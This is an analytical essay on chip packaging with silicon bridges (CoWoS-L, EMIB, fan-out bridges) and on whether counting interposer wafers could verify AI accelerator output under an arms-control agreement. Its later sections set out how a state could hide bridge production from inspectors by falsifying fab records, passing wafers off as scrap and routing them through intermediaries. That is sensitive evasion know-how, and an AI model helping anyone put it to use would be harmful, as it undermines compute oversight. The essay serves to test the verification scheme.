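AMD has shipped accelerators with bridges since its MI200 generation and calls its method the elevated fan-out bridge. "Fan-out" refers to wiring that spreads from a die's closely spaced contacts to a wider area, and "elevated" means the bridge lies above the package substrate. AMD's account in Chip Scale Review (2022) describes the bridge as thin enough to fit among the copper pillars under the dies. The manufacturer forms the pillars and bridges into one module by lithography, which positions the bridges more accurately than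 a cavity in a substrate does. It then attaches the logic dies and HBM, an order that *Enabling Heterogenous Integration Through Chiplet Architectures* (2024), a set of AMD slides, calls "die last". Finally, it mounts the module on a substrate with no cavity.

The MI250X, one of AMD's MI200 accelerators, has two logic dies of about 790 mm² and eight HBM stacks, the same arrangement as Nvidia's later Blackwell. AMD supplied tens of thousands of MI200 accelerators for one American supercomputer, Frontier, and a count of silicon interposers would have missed all of them.

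Dick James of the chip-analysis firm TechInsights suspected at the time that a packaging company, not TSMC, assembled the MI200. He pointed to a similar method from Siliconware Precision Industries (SPIL), a Taiwanese packaging company. His guess fits a later announcement by AMD (2026) that it was developing the next generation of the bridge with SPIL and another Taiwanese packager, ASE. A third company, PTI, has qualified a version that it builds on panels.

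AMD plans to use the new bridges in Venice, a server processor. Apple used a silicon bridge to join two M1 Max computer chips. A plant that makes bridges can therefore have many customers outside AI.

SPIL calls its method the fan-out embedded bridge. Chip Scale Review (2021) describes the steps, which differ from TSMC's mainly at the start. SPIL first lays down a wiring layer on a glass carrier, builds copper posts on it, and bonds the bridges to it with microbumps. It moulds compound around the posts and bridges, grinds the surface until the copper shows, and adds more wiring. It then attaches the logic and HBM dies. After a second moulding step, SPIL uses a laser to release the glass carrier and plates solder bumps onto the underside. As in CoWoS-L, the bridge sits inside an organic interposer and is placed before the main dies. SPIL began low-volume production in 2020 and can build packages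 with as many as 19 dies, nine of them bridges.

A newer version has TSVs in its bridges, and Lau wrote in Chip Scale Review that he considers its structure very similar to CoWoS-L. Lin, Ho and Wang (2024), in *Fan-Out Embedded Bridge with TSV (FO-EB-T) Package Solution for enhancing HPC application*, tested it with one logic die and eight HBM stacks on a module of about 3,000 mm², slightly larger than TSMC's first CoWoS-L product. The package passed 3,000 temperature cycles without cracks. One test package does not disprove Koopmanschap and Barten's claim that CoWoS has no alternative at comparable scale or yield. But TSMC is not the only company with the technique, so inspectors would have to watch the large packaging companies as well.

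IBM joins the bridge to the chips first, then mounts the assembly on the substrate as a unit. A machine presses the first chip and the bridge together under heat, then joins the second chip to the other end of the bridge. In the first version, the bridge was thicker than the surrounding solder bumps were high, so IBM had to machine a trench in the substrate. *Surface Silicon Bridge Direct Bonded Heterogeneous Integration (S-DBHi)* describes the solution, a thinner bridge and taller bumps. *Reliable Direct Bonded Heterogeneous Integration (DBHi) for AI Hardware* (Taneja, Pilger and colleagues, 2024) gives the thicknesses as 200 micrometres for the original bridge and 60 for the thinner one.

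They tested both versions on pairs of chips that together covered less than one reticle. With contacts 75 micrometres apart, the thin bridge had no failures after 2,000 temperature cycles. At 30 micrometres, they reported results only for the trench version. Every connection worked at first, but three of the five packages listed had broken connections by 1,000 cycles.

IBM has since tried gluing the chips' edges together first, which takes strain off the microbumps. *Direct Bridge Multi-die (DBrM) Package* reports no electrical failures after 2,000 cycles at the 30-micrometre pitch. Of these methods, IBM's needs the least special equipment because it uses no moulded interposer and, in later versions, no modified substrate. But the evidence for it comes from research samples, while AMD and TSMC have put their bridges into large numbers of accelerators.

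### What each method leaves to count

The simple audit depends on silicon interposer wafers, which only CoWoS-S produces. A CoWoS-L plant also processes wafers, and its product is also called an interposer, so an agreement would have to specify whether moulded interposers count. With IBM's method, auditors would have bridge wafers to look for and, in its first version, substrates with trenches. In the table, "special substrate" means a substrate with embedded bridges.

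| Method | Silicon interposer wafers | Reconstituted wafers | Bridge wafers | Special substrates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS-S | Yes, one interposer per package | No | No | No |
| CoWoS-L | No | Yes, one interposer per package | Yes, more than ten bridges in the three-reticle test package | No |
| EMIB | No | No | Yes, 12 to 20 bridges in recent large packages | Yes, one per package |
| Fan-out bridges (AMD, SPIL) | No | Yes, or panels in PTI's version | Yes, up to nine bridges in SPIL's 2021 design | No |

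## Could almost any mature fab make a bridge die?

EMIB, CoWoS-L and the fan-out methods all need bridge wafers, so an inspector might want to watch the fabs that make them. That is practical if only a few fabs can make them, but not if almost any mature fab (one that runs processes of 28 nanometres or coarser) can.

Most mature fabs with copper wiring could make the simplest bridge. Fewer could make one with vertical connections, capacitors or transistors, although even an advanced bridge probably doesn't need a leading-edge fab. The fab also needs a bridge design that fits the dies it will connect, and that design may be harder to get than the equipment.

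### Plain wiring on silicon

The early EMIB bridge has no transistors and no TSVs, only four metal layers with 2-micrometre lines. According to SemiWiki, the metal and the insulator between layers are also 2 micrometres thick. Chipmakers could print features of that size by the early 1980s. I-line steppers, lithography machines that use 365-nanometre ultraviolet light, are common in old fabs and print lines several times finer. Four layers of wiring, the vias between them and the contact pads take about eight patterning steps, compared with 40 or more for a 28-nanometre logic chip. Each bridge also fits within a single exposure, so the fab does not have to align adjoining exposures.

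The need for copper wiring limits the choice of fabs more than lithography does. Older fabs use aluminium wiring, which they deposit as a sheet and etch into lines. Copper is difficult to etch this way, so most fabs use the damascene method for copper. They etch trenches into an insulator, line them with a barrier that stops copper from spreading into the silicon, and plate copper over the whole wafer. They then polish away the copper outside the trenches. Chipmakers began adopting this method in the late 1990s, and it is standard in 300 mm logic fabs.

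Many fabs that run smaller, 200 mm wafers still use aluminium. An aluminium wire has about 60 percent more resistance than a copper one of the same size. Aluminium might still work for a short link to slow memory, especially if the fab made the wires thicker.

Packaging companies plate copper by a different method, called semi-additive. They cover a thin copper film with photoresist, pattern openings in the resist, and plate copper into them. They then remove the resist and etch away the exposed film. This works at 2 micrometres and avoids damascene polishing. A packaging company with a wafer line could therefore make a plain bridge itself, starting from a blank silicon wafer. The possible sources include most 300 mm logic fabs, some 200 mm fabs and some packaging plants, too many for an inspector to watch closely.

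### TSMC's two bridges and their TSVs

TSMC's bridges are more demanding to make. Hu and colleagues describe two versions, LSI-1 and LSI-2. Both begin as 300 mm wafers with TSVs and one layer of damascene copper, but they differ in the wiring above that layer.

LSI-1 uses dual damascene copper in silicate glass. The fab etches each trench together with the via holes beneath it, then fills both in one plating step. Its narrowest lines and gaps are 0.8 micrometres wide. LSI-2 uses semi-additive copper in polyimide, a polymer, with lines and gaps of at least 2 micrometres. An i-line stepper can print the wiring patterns for both, and a 65-nanometre logic fab routinely makes dual damascene wires much narrower than 0.8 micrometres.

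Finer wiring fits more connections but has higher resistance. One LSI-1 layer has room for 625 wires per millimetre of die edge, compared with 250 for LSI-2. But LSI-1 wires are narrower and slightly thinner (2 micrometres thick, compared with 2.3), so at minimum width they have only about a third of the cross-section. Based on the resistivity of copper, their resistance is roughly 11 ohms per millimetre, compared with 4 for LSI-2. As this difference would suggest, Hu and colleagues measured more signal loss in LSI-1 at high frequencies. A designer with enough room at the die edge might prefer the coarser bridge, which is also easier to make.

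Fewer fabs can make the TSVs than can make the wiring. To make TSVs, a fab etches narrow, deep holes into the silicon, typically about 10 micrometres wide and 100 deep. It coats the walls with an insulator and a barrier, then fills the holes with copper without leaving voids. The wafer must later be ground from the back until the copper shows.

An ordinary logic fab has no reason to own all of this equipment. Foundries that make silicon interposers have it, as do memory companies that stack their dies. Some makers of image sensors and miniature mechanical sensors have at least the deep etching tools. A fab without TSV equipment could send finished wafers to a packaging company that can add the vias from the back. That widens the choice of fabs but adds a second company that inspectors could watch.

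### Capacitors and newer memory

Some bridges also contain capacitors to steady the voltage. Hu and colleagues cite earlier TSMC work in which trench capacitors reduced the impedance of the power supply by 93 percent and the first voltage dip by 72 percent. To make these capacitors, a fab must etch deep, narrow trenches and coat their walls evenly with several extremely thin films of metal and insulator. Memory makers have comparable skills, because ordinary computer memory stores each bit in a tiny capacitor.

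UMC, a mature-node foundry, has already matched TSMC in capacitor density. TSMC's newer capacitors have three times the capacitance per unit area of its first ones. TrendForce's *UMC Reportedly Lands Qualcomm Deal for Advanced Packaging, Mass Production in 1Q26* (2025) reports that the capacitors in a UMC interposer reach an even higher density, 1,500 nanofarads per square millimetre compared with TSMC's 1,100. The interposer had passed Qualcomm's electrical tests and entered trial production. Intel's EMIB-T instead uses flat capacitors, which Ahmad and colleagues put at 500 nanofarads per square millimetre. That is about the density of the capacitors in 18A, one of Intel's most advanced logic processes, so a fab copying this bridge exactly might need newer deposition equipment.

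A bridge maker can avoid the problem because the capacitors don't have to be in the bridge. TrendForce's *PSMC Reportedly Becomes Intel’s Exclusive EMIB Silicon Capacitor Supplier* (2026) reports that PSMC, another Taiwanese foundry, makes separate silicon capacitors for EMIB-T packages. Its capacity is fully booked. It plans to process 5,000 capacitor wafers of 200 mm and 8,000 to 10,000 of 300 mm a month by the second half of 2027. Wccftech's *Intel’s EMIB-T Packaging Pulls Two More Taiwanese Suppliers Into Google’s TPU Orbit* relays a Chinese-language press report that PSMC and the design company AP Memory have joined the supply chain for Google's accelerators, and mentions possible shortages of these capacitors. For a package that depends on them, the capacitors may be harder to get than the bridges.

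The closely spaced contacts of newer HBM are easy to print, since even a 25-micrometre pitch is coarse for a fab. The extra wiring that connects to them is a bigger change. According to Ahmad and colleagues, Samsung estimates that HBM4E could need twice as many interposer layers as HBM3E and five times as many as HBM2. Samsung proposes an interposer with eight layers, and Intel's newest bridge has ten.

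Logic foundries often build as many layers as the newer bridges need. Memory fabs usually build only a few, so they would find these bridges harder to make even if they had all the TSV equipment. Bridge layers are also thicker than most layers in an ordinary logic chip, and thick copper strains the wafer and can bend it.

Changing the memory can make the wiring easier. Ahmad and colleagues describe a design by the chip company Marvell that replaces the base die, the bottom die in an HBM stack, with a custom one. This shortens the connection to the logic die from 6.5 to 1.5 mm. Marvell could then reach 4.1 terabytes per second per stack through 2-micrometre wires in an organic interposer, without fine silicon wiring. But the custom base die needs an advanced logic process, so a state without access to one would gain nothing from this design.

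### Bridges with transistors

All the bridges so far are passive, so a circuit in one die has to drive the signal across the bridge to the other. Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026), in *ISSCC 2026*, describe an active bridge from TSMC, whose transistors restore the signal on the way. This allows the matching circuits in the logic dies to be smaller. TSMC reduced their depth from 1,043 to 850 micrometres and the bump pitch from 45 to 38.8 micrometres. The link uses 0.36 picojoules per bit, including 0.07 for the bridge's circuits.

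To make this bridge, a fab needs a complete transistor process, fine wiring, TSVs, and any capacitors the design includes. That rules out packaging plants and fabs that make only passive parts. Every mature logic fab can make transistors, but few also have TSVs.

The transistors probably don't have to be advanced. At the same conference, Intel presented a die-to-die link built on its 22-nanometre process. It ran at up to 48 gigabits per second on each wire over as much as 30 mm of ordinary package substrate. TSMC's active bridge ran at 32 gigabits per second, or 38.4 at a higher voltage. Intel's result shows that links this fast are possible on a process more than a decade old, but the circuits are different, so it doesn't prove that a 22-nanometre fab could reproduce TSMC's bridge.

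TSMC's result comes from a test device, and Ahmad and colleagues list active bridges among Intel's future plans. A state secretly building accelerators could use passive bridges, as companies with access to better ones still do. The table lists the likely sources for each type, based on the equipment.

| Bridge | What the fab needs | Who is likely to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, 2-micrometre lines, no TSVs | Old lithography and copper plating | Most 300 mm logic fabs, some 200 mm fabs, some packaging plants |
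| LSI-2 | TSVs, one damascene layer, copper and polymer wiring | Interposer foundries and some memory or image-sensor makers |
| LSI-1 | TSVs and dual damascene copper | Interposer foundries and a few other fabs with TSVs |
| Passive, with trench capacitors | Deep trenches and very thin films | TSMC, UMC and probably some memory makers |
| Active | A transistor process and TSVs | Logic foundries with TSV lines |

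### Making a bridge that works in the package

Even a well-wired bridge works only if the pads at one end match the bumps on the memory and the pads at the other end match the bumps on the logic die. The memory side is fairly easy because a public standard fixes the interface, so that an accelerator can use HBM from any supplier. On the logic side, the bump layout differs between accelerators. A state that designed its own logic die would know the layout, but one that had diverted a company's dies would need the company's drawings or have to work out what each bump did.

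Links between logic dies vary too. UCIe, an open standard for such links, specifies a hexagonal pattern of bumps, while TSMC's active bridge uses a square grid. A bridge made for one pattern would not fit the other, even if both carried the same number of signals.

The designer also has to keep the signals readable, because each wire loses some of its signal and picks up interference from its neighbours. In the analysis that SemiWiki reproduces, Intel started with a 1-volt signal and required at least 200 millivolts between a one and a zero at the receiver, after allowing for interference. Designers meet such a target by trading off the number of wires, their length and the shielding between them.

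Faster memory leaves less time to read each bit. A bit lasts 500 picoseconds at the 2 gigabits per second of early HBM2, but only 83 picoseconds at the 12 gigabits per second that Intel simulated for HBM4E. Intel had to route each connection according to its length. It put the longest connections on a layer where only about 28 percent of the path ran through the most crowded wiring, and shorter ones on a lower layer where about 84 percent did. Better fab equipment can't make up for a bad layout, so anyone copying a recent bridge would need experienced designers and accurate simulation. A slower bridge for HBM2 would leave much more room for design errors.

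Before assembly, someone has to thin the wafer, cut it up and find the faulty bridges. Thinning requires a precise grinder and a temporary support for the fragile wafer. Packaging companies and makers of stacked memory already have this equipment, so the fab doesn't need its own. Testing a passive bridge mainly means checking for broken wires and short circuits, but the probes have to reach pads that may be less than 50 micrometres apart. The bridge has no circuits to send data through its wires at full speed, so some problems may only appear after assembly.

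An active bridge is harder to make but easier to test. TSMC can test it alone, again with the dies attached, and once more in the finished package. Ahmad and colleagues report that the bridge reached the same speeds alone as in the full package. Testing it alone helps a manufacturer avoid wasting scarce logic dies and HBM on bad bridges.

### Who makes bridges today

The companies that sell the packaging also control the bridge designs. Intel offers design as a service. Its engineers agree on the contact layout with the customer and then produce a matching bridge. Mahajan told SemiWiki that Intel could customise the bridge for each link in a package. TSMC has its own bridge processes. In both cases, the company that designs a bridge doesn't have to manufacture it.

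UMC is the best documented outside supplier. Chief executive Jason Wang confirmed in the *Q2 2026 United Microelectronics Corp Earnings Call* (2026) that the company had bridge dies and separate trench capacitors in production. Another UMC manager said the same in April, according to MarketBeat's *United Microelectronics Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). The connection to Intel is less certain because TrendForce's report of it relies on unnamed sources, who place the work on mature 300 mm lines in Taiwan and Singapore.

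UMC sells mostly older processes, and 22 and 28 nanometres together bring in 37 percent of its revenue. Its example is therefore good evidence that a bridge doesn't need a leading-edge fab, but weaker evidence that almost any mature fab could make one. According to TrendForce, UMC used TSVs in work on AMD graphics processors about ten years earlier, and by 2025 it had set up a packaging line in Singapore. Few mature foundries have that experience. UMC also had customers who could supply designs and packaging companies that could use the finished bridges.

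UMC makes bridges but not complete packages, so someone watching it would see only one of the parts. Wang said the company would broaden its packaging business but would not offer its own version of CoWoS. Someone watching only the plants that assemble accelerators would miss UMC.

Bridges would also be hard to notice among UMC's other products. The company shipped the equivalent of 1.13 million 300 mm wafers in the second quarter of 2026. It expected about $300 million in AI-related revenue for the year, a low single-digit percentage of its sales, and that figure includes power management and communication chips. An inspector could learn almost nothing about bridges from the fab's total output and would need records for individual products.

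### Would American export controls notice a bridge?

The two American rules that come closest to covering bridges are one from December 2024 and the foundry due diligence rule from January 2025. The Commerce Department issued the foundry rule alongside the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, but it left the foundry rule in place. Some of the rules' thresholds may have changed by late 2026.

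The foundry rule covers logic chips made at 16/14 nanometres or below. CSIS explains that exporters need an approved or authorised company to attest to the performance of every such chip, even one too weak to require a licence. The rule also lowered the threshold for an advanced AI chip from 50 billion transistors to roughly 30 to 40 billion, depending partly on whether the chip contains HBM. A passive bridge has no transistors and does no computing, so it falls outside both tests. A packaging company would have to account for the logic dies it received but not for the bridges that joined them.

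An active bridge, by contrast, could need an attestation under the American rule if a foundry made it at 16/14 nanometres or below, even though it would have far too few transistors to count as an AI chip. At 22 or 28 nanometres it would need none. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its limit at 28 nanometres, so it could cover an active bridge that the American rule does not.

The December 2024 controls cover memory and manufacturing equipment. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* explains that they restrict sales to China of HBM that delivers more than 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack delivers about 7.4. The rule allows sales of HBM2 if the buyer doesn't use it for AI chips. These restrictions apply to the memory, so a seller could export a bridge for the same package without a licence under this rule.

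The equipment controls only partly affect bridges. They cover advanced machines for making TSVs, which are mainly useful for HBM, and deliberately exclude machines for older chips. Early EMIB bridges need no TSVs. CSIS quotes analysts at SemiAnalysis, who argue that Chinese fabs have bought many advanced tools by saying they were for 28-nanometre production. If they are right, many of these fabs have better equipment than a simple bridge requires.

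Rules based on the customer could cover a bridge whatever its design. In 2020 the United States barred TSMC from making chips designed by Huawei because TSMC relied on American equipment. The same principle could stop a Taiwanese foundry from making Huawei's bridges, if the foundry knew who the customer was. CSIS's industry sources say that Huawei and other Chinese firms have used shell companies to buy restricted equipment. A bridge order would be easier to disguise because the die has so many uses outside AI.

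These controls have little force when both companies are in China. CSIS reports that the United States doesn't expect to enforce its newest equipment rule against Chinese firms operating there. A Chinese fab could therefore supply bridges to a Chinese accelerator maker without either reporting the sale to American officials.

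## Would an audit of interposer wafer starts miss packages built with bridges?

It depends on which wafers the inspectors count. If they count only silicon interposer wafers, they will miss every package built with bridges. If they also count the moulded interposers that TSMC builds on carrier wafers, they will find CoWoS-L packages but not EMIB ones. Besides logic and memory wafers, an EMIB package needs only the wafers that its bridges are cut from, and very few of those are enough for a batch of accelerators large enough to matter.

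### How many wafers a million accelerators need

TSMC's three-reticle test package is a convenient example because Hu and colleagues give the size of its interposer, 43 × 58 mm. Engineers often use a standard formula to estimate how many pieces of area *S* fit on a round wafer of diameter *d*:

pieces per wafer ≈ π*d*² / (4*S*) − π*d* / √(2*S*)

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the area of one piece. The second subtracts the pieces that the curved rim cuts off. For a 300 mm wafer and a 2,494 mm² interposer, the terms are 28.3 and 13.3, so 15 interposers fit. A million accelerators would then need about 67,000 interposer wafers, before any loss to defects.

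The formula's estimate is too low for interposers this large. A wafer has room for 20, which would reduce the total to 50,000 wafers. An inspector who wants an upper limit on output should use the real layout. If the inspector assumed 15, a plant could report 15 accelerators from each wafer and divert the interposers for another five.

The number of interposers that fit on a wafer also varies widely between products. Chip Scale Review (2023) mentions that TSMC made one-reticle interposers for Xilinx, a maker of programmable chips. By the same formula, a wafer holds about 62 of these.

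The example needs a number and a size for the bridges. Hu and colleagues put more than ten in the test package, so 11 is the lowest possible number. The size is harder to establish. TechInsights took apart an Nvidia Blackwell accelerator from a server, and its *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) confirms that the accelerator has bridges in place of a single silicon interposer, but the dimensions of those bridges are not public.

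A reasonable assumption for the area of a bridge is 40 mm². A 4 × 10 mm strip would have that area and be about as long as an HBM stack is wide. Intel's 3 × 18 mm test bridge has an area of 54 mm². In 2019, Intel told SemiWiki that the largest bridge it could conceive of was 200 mm².

The table compares these sizes, using the standard formula throughout. The last column is for 1,600 accelerators because that many H100s could, in about a week, exceed the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

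| Silicon in each package | Pieces per wafer | Packages per wafer | Wafers for a million packages | Wafers for 1,600 packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One interposer, 43 × 58 mm | 15 | 15 | 67,000 | 107 |
| 11 bridges of 40 mm² | 1,660 | 150 | 6,600 | 11 |
| 11 bridges of 54 mm² | 1,220 | 110 | 9,000 | 15 |
| 11 bridges of 200 mm² | 306 | 28 | 36,000 | 58 |

Bridges of 40 mm² reduce the number of wafers needed by a factor of ten. Eleven of the largest bridges would cover nearly as much area as the interposer they replace, but they still need just over half as many wafers because small pieces waste much less of the wafer's edge.

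The last column matters most for an arms control agreement. Fabs usually move 300 mm wafers in sealed boxes of 25. One box of wafers with 40 mm² bridges would hold enough bridges for about 3,800 accelerators. Even if a third of the bridges failed their tests, 16 wafers would be enough for 1,600 accelerators.

Larger packages need more bridges, but the bridges would still take few wafers. Intel's new 120 × 120 mm package contains 20, and TechPowerUp reports that packages of this size could hold up to 12 HBM stacks. If each bridge had the dimensions of Intel's test bridge, one wafer would supply enough bridges for about 60 packages, and a million packages would need some 16,000 wafers.

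### Comparing the bridges with a mature fab's output

A large mature fab might start 40,000 300 mm wafers a month, or 480,000 a year. Bridges for a million accelerators would take up 1.4 percent of those wafers if each bridge were 40 mm². At 200 mm² each, they would take up 7.5 percent, which might be noticeable in one fab over a year. The 11 wafers needed for 1,600 accelerators would be about one in every 44,000 that the fab starts in a year.

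UMC, which already makes bridges, has several fabs and shipped wafers in the second quarter of 2026 at a rate equivalent to about 4.5 million 300 mm wafers a year. The bridges for a million accelerators would use about 0.15 percent of that output, or 0.8 percent at the largest size.

Many other companies run mature fabs, including those that make their own chips for cars, displays and power supplies. Together, the world's mature fabs probably produce far more than five times UMC's output. Even if they produced just five times as much, the bridges for a million accelerators would be about 0.03 percent of the total, or 0.16 percent at the largest bridge size.

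DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts that the industry will ship 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027. If each contained 11 bridges of 40 mm², the bridges would need about 172,000 wafers, less than 4 percent of what UMC alone ships in a year.

A fab's orders can rise or fall by several percent from one quarter to the next for ordinary commercial reasons. Even an inspector who knew the fab's exact number of wafer starts therefore could not tell whether a few dozen of them had secretly become bridges.

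### What the quoted CoWoS capacity measures

Analysts usually state CoWoS capacity in wafers per month. These are packaging wafers, to which TSMC attaches the logic dies and HBM. The packaging wafer is a silicon interposer wafer in CoWoS-S and a reconstituted wafer in CoWoS-L. The capacity figure excludes the wafers that the bridges came from.

A rough calculation supports this reading. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports market talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month, or 2.4 million a year. DIGITIMES expects 85.8 percent of the accelerators shipped in 2027, or about 22 million, to use TSMC's packaging. That is about nine accelerators per wafer. A wafer holds seven interposers for Nvidia's Rubin or 15 to 20 three-reticle interposers, so nine is plausible for a mix of the two. If the figure counted bridge wafers, each wafer would have to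 supply more than 100 accelerators.

Nvidia's A100 and H100 accelerators both used CoWoS-S, so an inspector could have estimated the maximum number produced by counting silicon interposers. This method stopped working with the next generation, Blackwell, which needed a link of 10 terabytes per second between its two logic dies. CoWoS-L provides that link through bridges. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shifts to CoWoS-L packaging for Blackwell GPU production ramp-up* quotes Nvidia as saying that it would convert CoWoS-S capacity to CoWoS-L, not cut its orders. Because both are counted in the same unit, the quoted capacity can stay the same or grow during such a conversion while the number of silicon interposers falls.

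TSMC doesn't publish how much of its CoWoS capacity goes to each type. In January 2025, TrendForce's *CoWoS Expected at Twofold Growth in 2025* forecast that CoWoS-L would account for more than half of the capacity that year. The share has probably grown since. Chen and Chen, in *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27*, report that Nvidia has reserved most of the capacity for those two years. Nvidia's Blackwell uses CoWoS-L, and the interposer for its Rubin, at 5.5 reticles, is too large for CoWoS-S. Above 3.3 reticles, TSMC recommends CoWoS-L or CoWoS-R, which has neither a silicon interposer nor bridges.

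TrendForce expects CoWoS-L to remain the main package for AI chips until 2028, despite competition from EMIB-T, because TSMC's method is more mature and has better yields (界面, *机构：预计至2028年，CoWoS-L仍将是AI芯片的主流封装方案*, 2026).

An audit of silicon interposers alone would therefore already miss most of TSMC's output. Investors estimate that TSMC's capacity could reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month in 2026, according to TrendForce. If half of that is CoWoS-L, 60,000 to 70,000 wafers a month contain no silicon interposer. At seven to 15 packages per wafer, they could supply about 400,000 to a million accelerators a month. TSMC makes these accelerators openly, but the inspectors' count would not include them.

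The estimates are too rough to replace a plant's own records. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the market research firm IDC, puts TSMC's target at 125,000 wafers a month, within the investors' range. But that range spans 20,000 wafers a month, enough to make interposers for 300,000 three-reticle accelerators. Epoch AI notes that TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch relied on outside estimates, which ranged from 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025.

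Capacity can also exceed production. In June 2026 demand for CoWoS exceeded supply by around 20 percent, according to TrendForce, so TSMC had good reason to run its lines at full capacity. Investors expected the gap to narrow to about 10 percent by the end of the year and to shrink further in 2027. Once there is spare capacity, an upper limit based on total capacity will leave room for many undeclared accelerators that may never have been made.

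### Counting moulded interposers as well

The formula from the original proposal, *N* ≤ *W* × *n*, still works for CoWoS-L if *W* includes reconstituted wafers. Each package needs its own interposer, which has to lie under all the dies whatever it is made of. Shrinking the bridges saves silicon, but it doesn't let a manufacturer fit more interposers on a packaging wafer. Gardner, arguing for Intel's method, writes that a plant can make TSMC's small bridges efficiently, but that the full-size interposer around them still requires a lot of wafer capacity.

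An inspector would have to decide what counts as a start. Counting purchases of blank silicon wafers would be misleading, because the reconstituted interposer sits on a temporary carrier that the plant removes and may reuse. It would be better to count a start when the plant places the bridges among the copper pillars, because every CoWoS-L interposer has to go through that step before the plant attaches any logic dies or HBM.

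Moulding machines would be easier to monitor, but the inspector would need to know the process. In CoWoS-L the plant moulds each wafer twice, first around the bridges and pillars and later around the logic dies and HBM. In CoWoS-S it does only the second step. A simple counter on the machines would therefore count each CoWoS-L wafer twice. On a line that makes both types, the inspector could not work out the number of interposers from the total without knowing how many wafers of each type had passed through.

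The inspectors would also have to check companies other than TSMC. TrendForce mentions 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of new capacity at outside packaging companies, a little under a third of the industry's total. Some of these companies have their own bridge technologies, which TrendForce says include ASE's FOCoS-Bridge and SPIL's fan-out embedded bridge. DIGITIMES forecasts that about 3.7 million accelerators in 2027 will use packaging from companies other than TSMC.

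Wafers may not remain the right unit either. TrendForce's *TSMC Accelerates CoPoS Development* (2026) reports that TSMC has settled on 310 × 310 mm panels for CoPoS, its square-panel packaging method, and plans pilot production in 2027 and mass production in the second half of 2028. Ignoring margins, one panel has room for 35 interposers of 43 × 58 mm, compared with 20 on a wafer. An agreement that referred only to wafers would omit CoPoS, and one that counted each panel as a wafer would undercount interposers. Finished interposer area would be a safer unit because it works the same way for panels and wafers.

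With these adjustments, inspectors could still monitor CoWoS-L and the similar packages that AMD and SPIL make at the plants they know about. This count would miss a secret packaging plant, but so would a count of silicon interposers.

EMIB packages skip all of these steps because their bridges go directly into the substrate. EMIB's market share may stay small for several years, but even a small share is enough to defeat the audit. If only 1 percent of the accelerators in the 2027 forecast used EMIB, there would be 260,000 such packages, more than 160 times the batch of 1,600. At 20 bridges of 54 mm² per package, they would need only about 4,300 bridge wafers.

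### Could inspectors audit the bridge wafers?

A supporter of wafer audits could reply that bridge wafers, though few, could still be detected, because some fab has to make them and modern fabs keep detailed records. An inspector could check those records, the masks that carry the bridge's pattern, and the shipments that leave the fab. Each source could reveal a bridge under some conditions, but a state that wanted to hide 11 wafers could probably evade all three checks.

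#### Production records

A fab's software tracks every box of wafers. It normally stores a product code, the number of wafers, and the machine, recipe and time for each step. If nobody has falsified the records, an inspector could search them for wafers that received wiring but no transistors.

The record for one of TSMC's passive bridges would show steps for making TSVs and copper wiring, but none for building transistor gates or implanting the atoms that make silicon conduct. This sequence would be unusual in a fab that mostly makes logic chips.

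The search would also find many harmless products. Silicon interposers, the inductors and filters used in radios, and the separate silicon capacitors that PSMC makes all need nearly the same steps as bridges. Packaging companies also order wafers with only wiring to test their joints, like the chains of connections in TSMC's reliability tests. But the search would miss active bridges, because they have transistors.

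A state that controls a fab can also falsify its records. It could enter the bridges under another product code or report them as scrap. If a fab that starts 40,000 wafers a month loses 1 percent of them, it scraps about 13 a day. The state could hide the bridges for 1,600 accelerators in one day's scrap. It could also claim that missing wafers were test wafers, which fabs process but never sell.

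The inspector could check for missing wafers by asking to see the scrapped ones. But to notice 11 missing wafers out of 480,000, a fab's accounts would have to be accurate to about 0.002 percent. The interposer plant in the earlier example needed accounts accurate to only about 1 percent.

#### Masks and finished wafers

The pattern on a fab's masks is the best evidence of what a product is for. A bridge between a logic die and HBM has two groups of closely spaced pads joined by many parallel wires. One group normally has to match the contacts under the memory, which follow a public standard, so an inspector with the mask files could quickly recognise a memory bridge by comparing its pads with the standard.

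The mask files would be less helpful for bridges between logic dies, whose pads follow no single standard. In CoWoS-L, a layer of copper wiring lies between the bridge and the microbumps. A designer could partly disguise a memory bridge by using that layer to move some of the connections, so that the pads on the bridge no longer matched the memory exactly. This would be difficult with thousands of contacts, and the extra wiring could weaken the signals.

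Even a bridge clearly designed to connect memory doesn't prove that a package is an AI accelerator. SemiWiki's report on Intel's workshop describes bridges that connect HBM to Intel's Stratix programmable chips, and others inside Kaby Lake processor modules with separate graphics chips. AMD and Apple have used or plan to use bridges in ordinary computer products. An inspector who found a legitimate bridge design would still need to know where the finished bridges went.

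An inspector also can't learn much about quantity from masks, because a fab can print thousands of wafers with one set. A bridge can share a set with other dies. About 18 bridges of 4 × 10 mm fit in a single exposure, so a designer could put one among 17 harmless dies. If all the bridges in a package had the same design, the fab would need about 190 wafers to supply 1,600 accelerators with this shared set. That is many more than it would need with a dedicated set, but they would still fit in eight boxes.

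A fab could make a small batch with 2-micrometre lines without masks, because some lithography machines draw the pattern directly onto the wafer with light. These machines are slow, but that matters little for a dozen wafers with a few layers each.

Inspectors could also examine finished wafers, since the pads on the surface are large enough to see under an ordinary microscope. But bridges for a secret project would probably travel together in one box, and a fab that makes 480,000 wafers a year fills about 19,000 boxes. Inspectors who chose boxes at random would have to open half of them to have an even chance of finding the right one.

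#### Shipments

A shipping record normally gives the number of wafers, a product code and the recipient. The recipient is the most useful part. If a mature fab with no other packaging business began sending wafers to a company that assembles accelerators, an inspector would have a good reason to ask about them.

An intermediary could hide where the wafers end up. They have to be thinned, tested and cut before assembly, and a separate company can do that work. The fab's records would then list that company, whose other customers might make phones or cars. Inspectors would have to follow the wafers through at least one more firm to learn their destination.

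A shipment of the 17,600 bridges for 1,600 accelerators, at 40 mm² each and thinned to 75 micrometres as in EMIB, would weigh about 120 grams and fit in hand luggage. The bridges for a million accelerators would weigh less than 80 kilograms.

#### Where a direct audit could work

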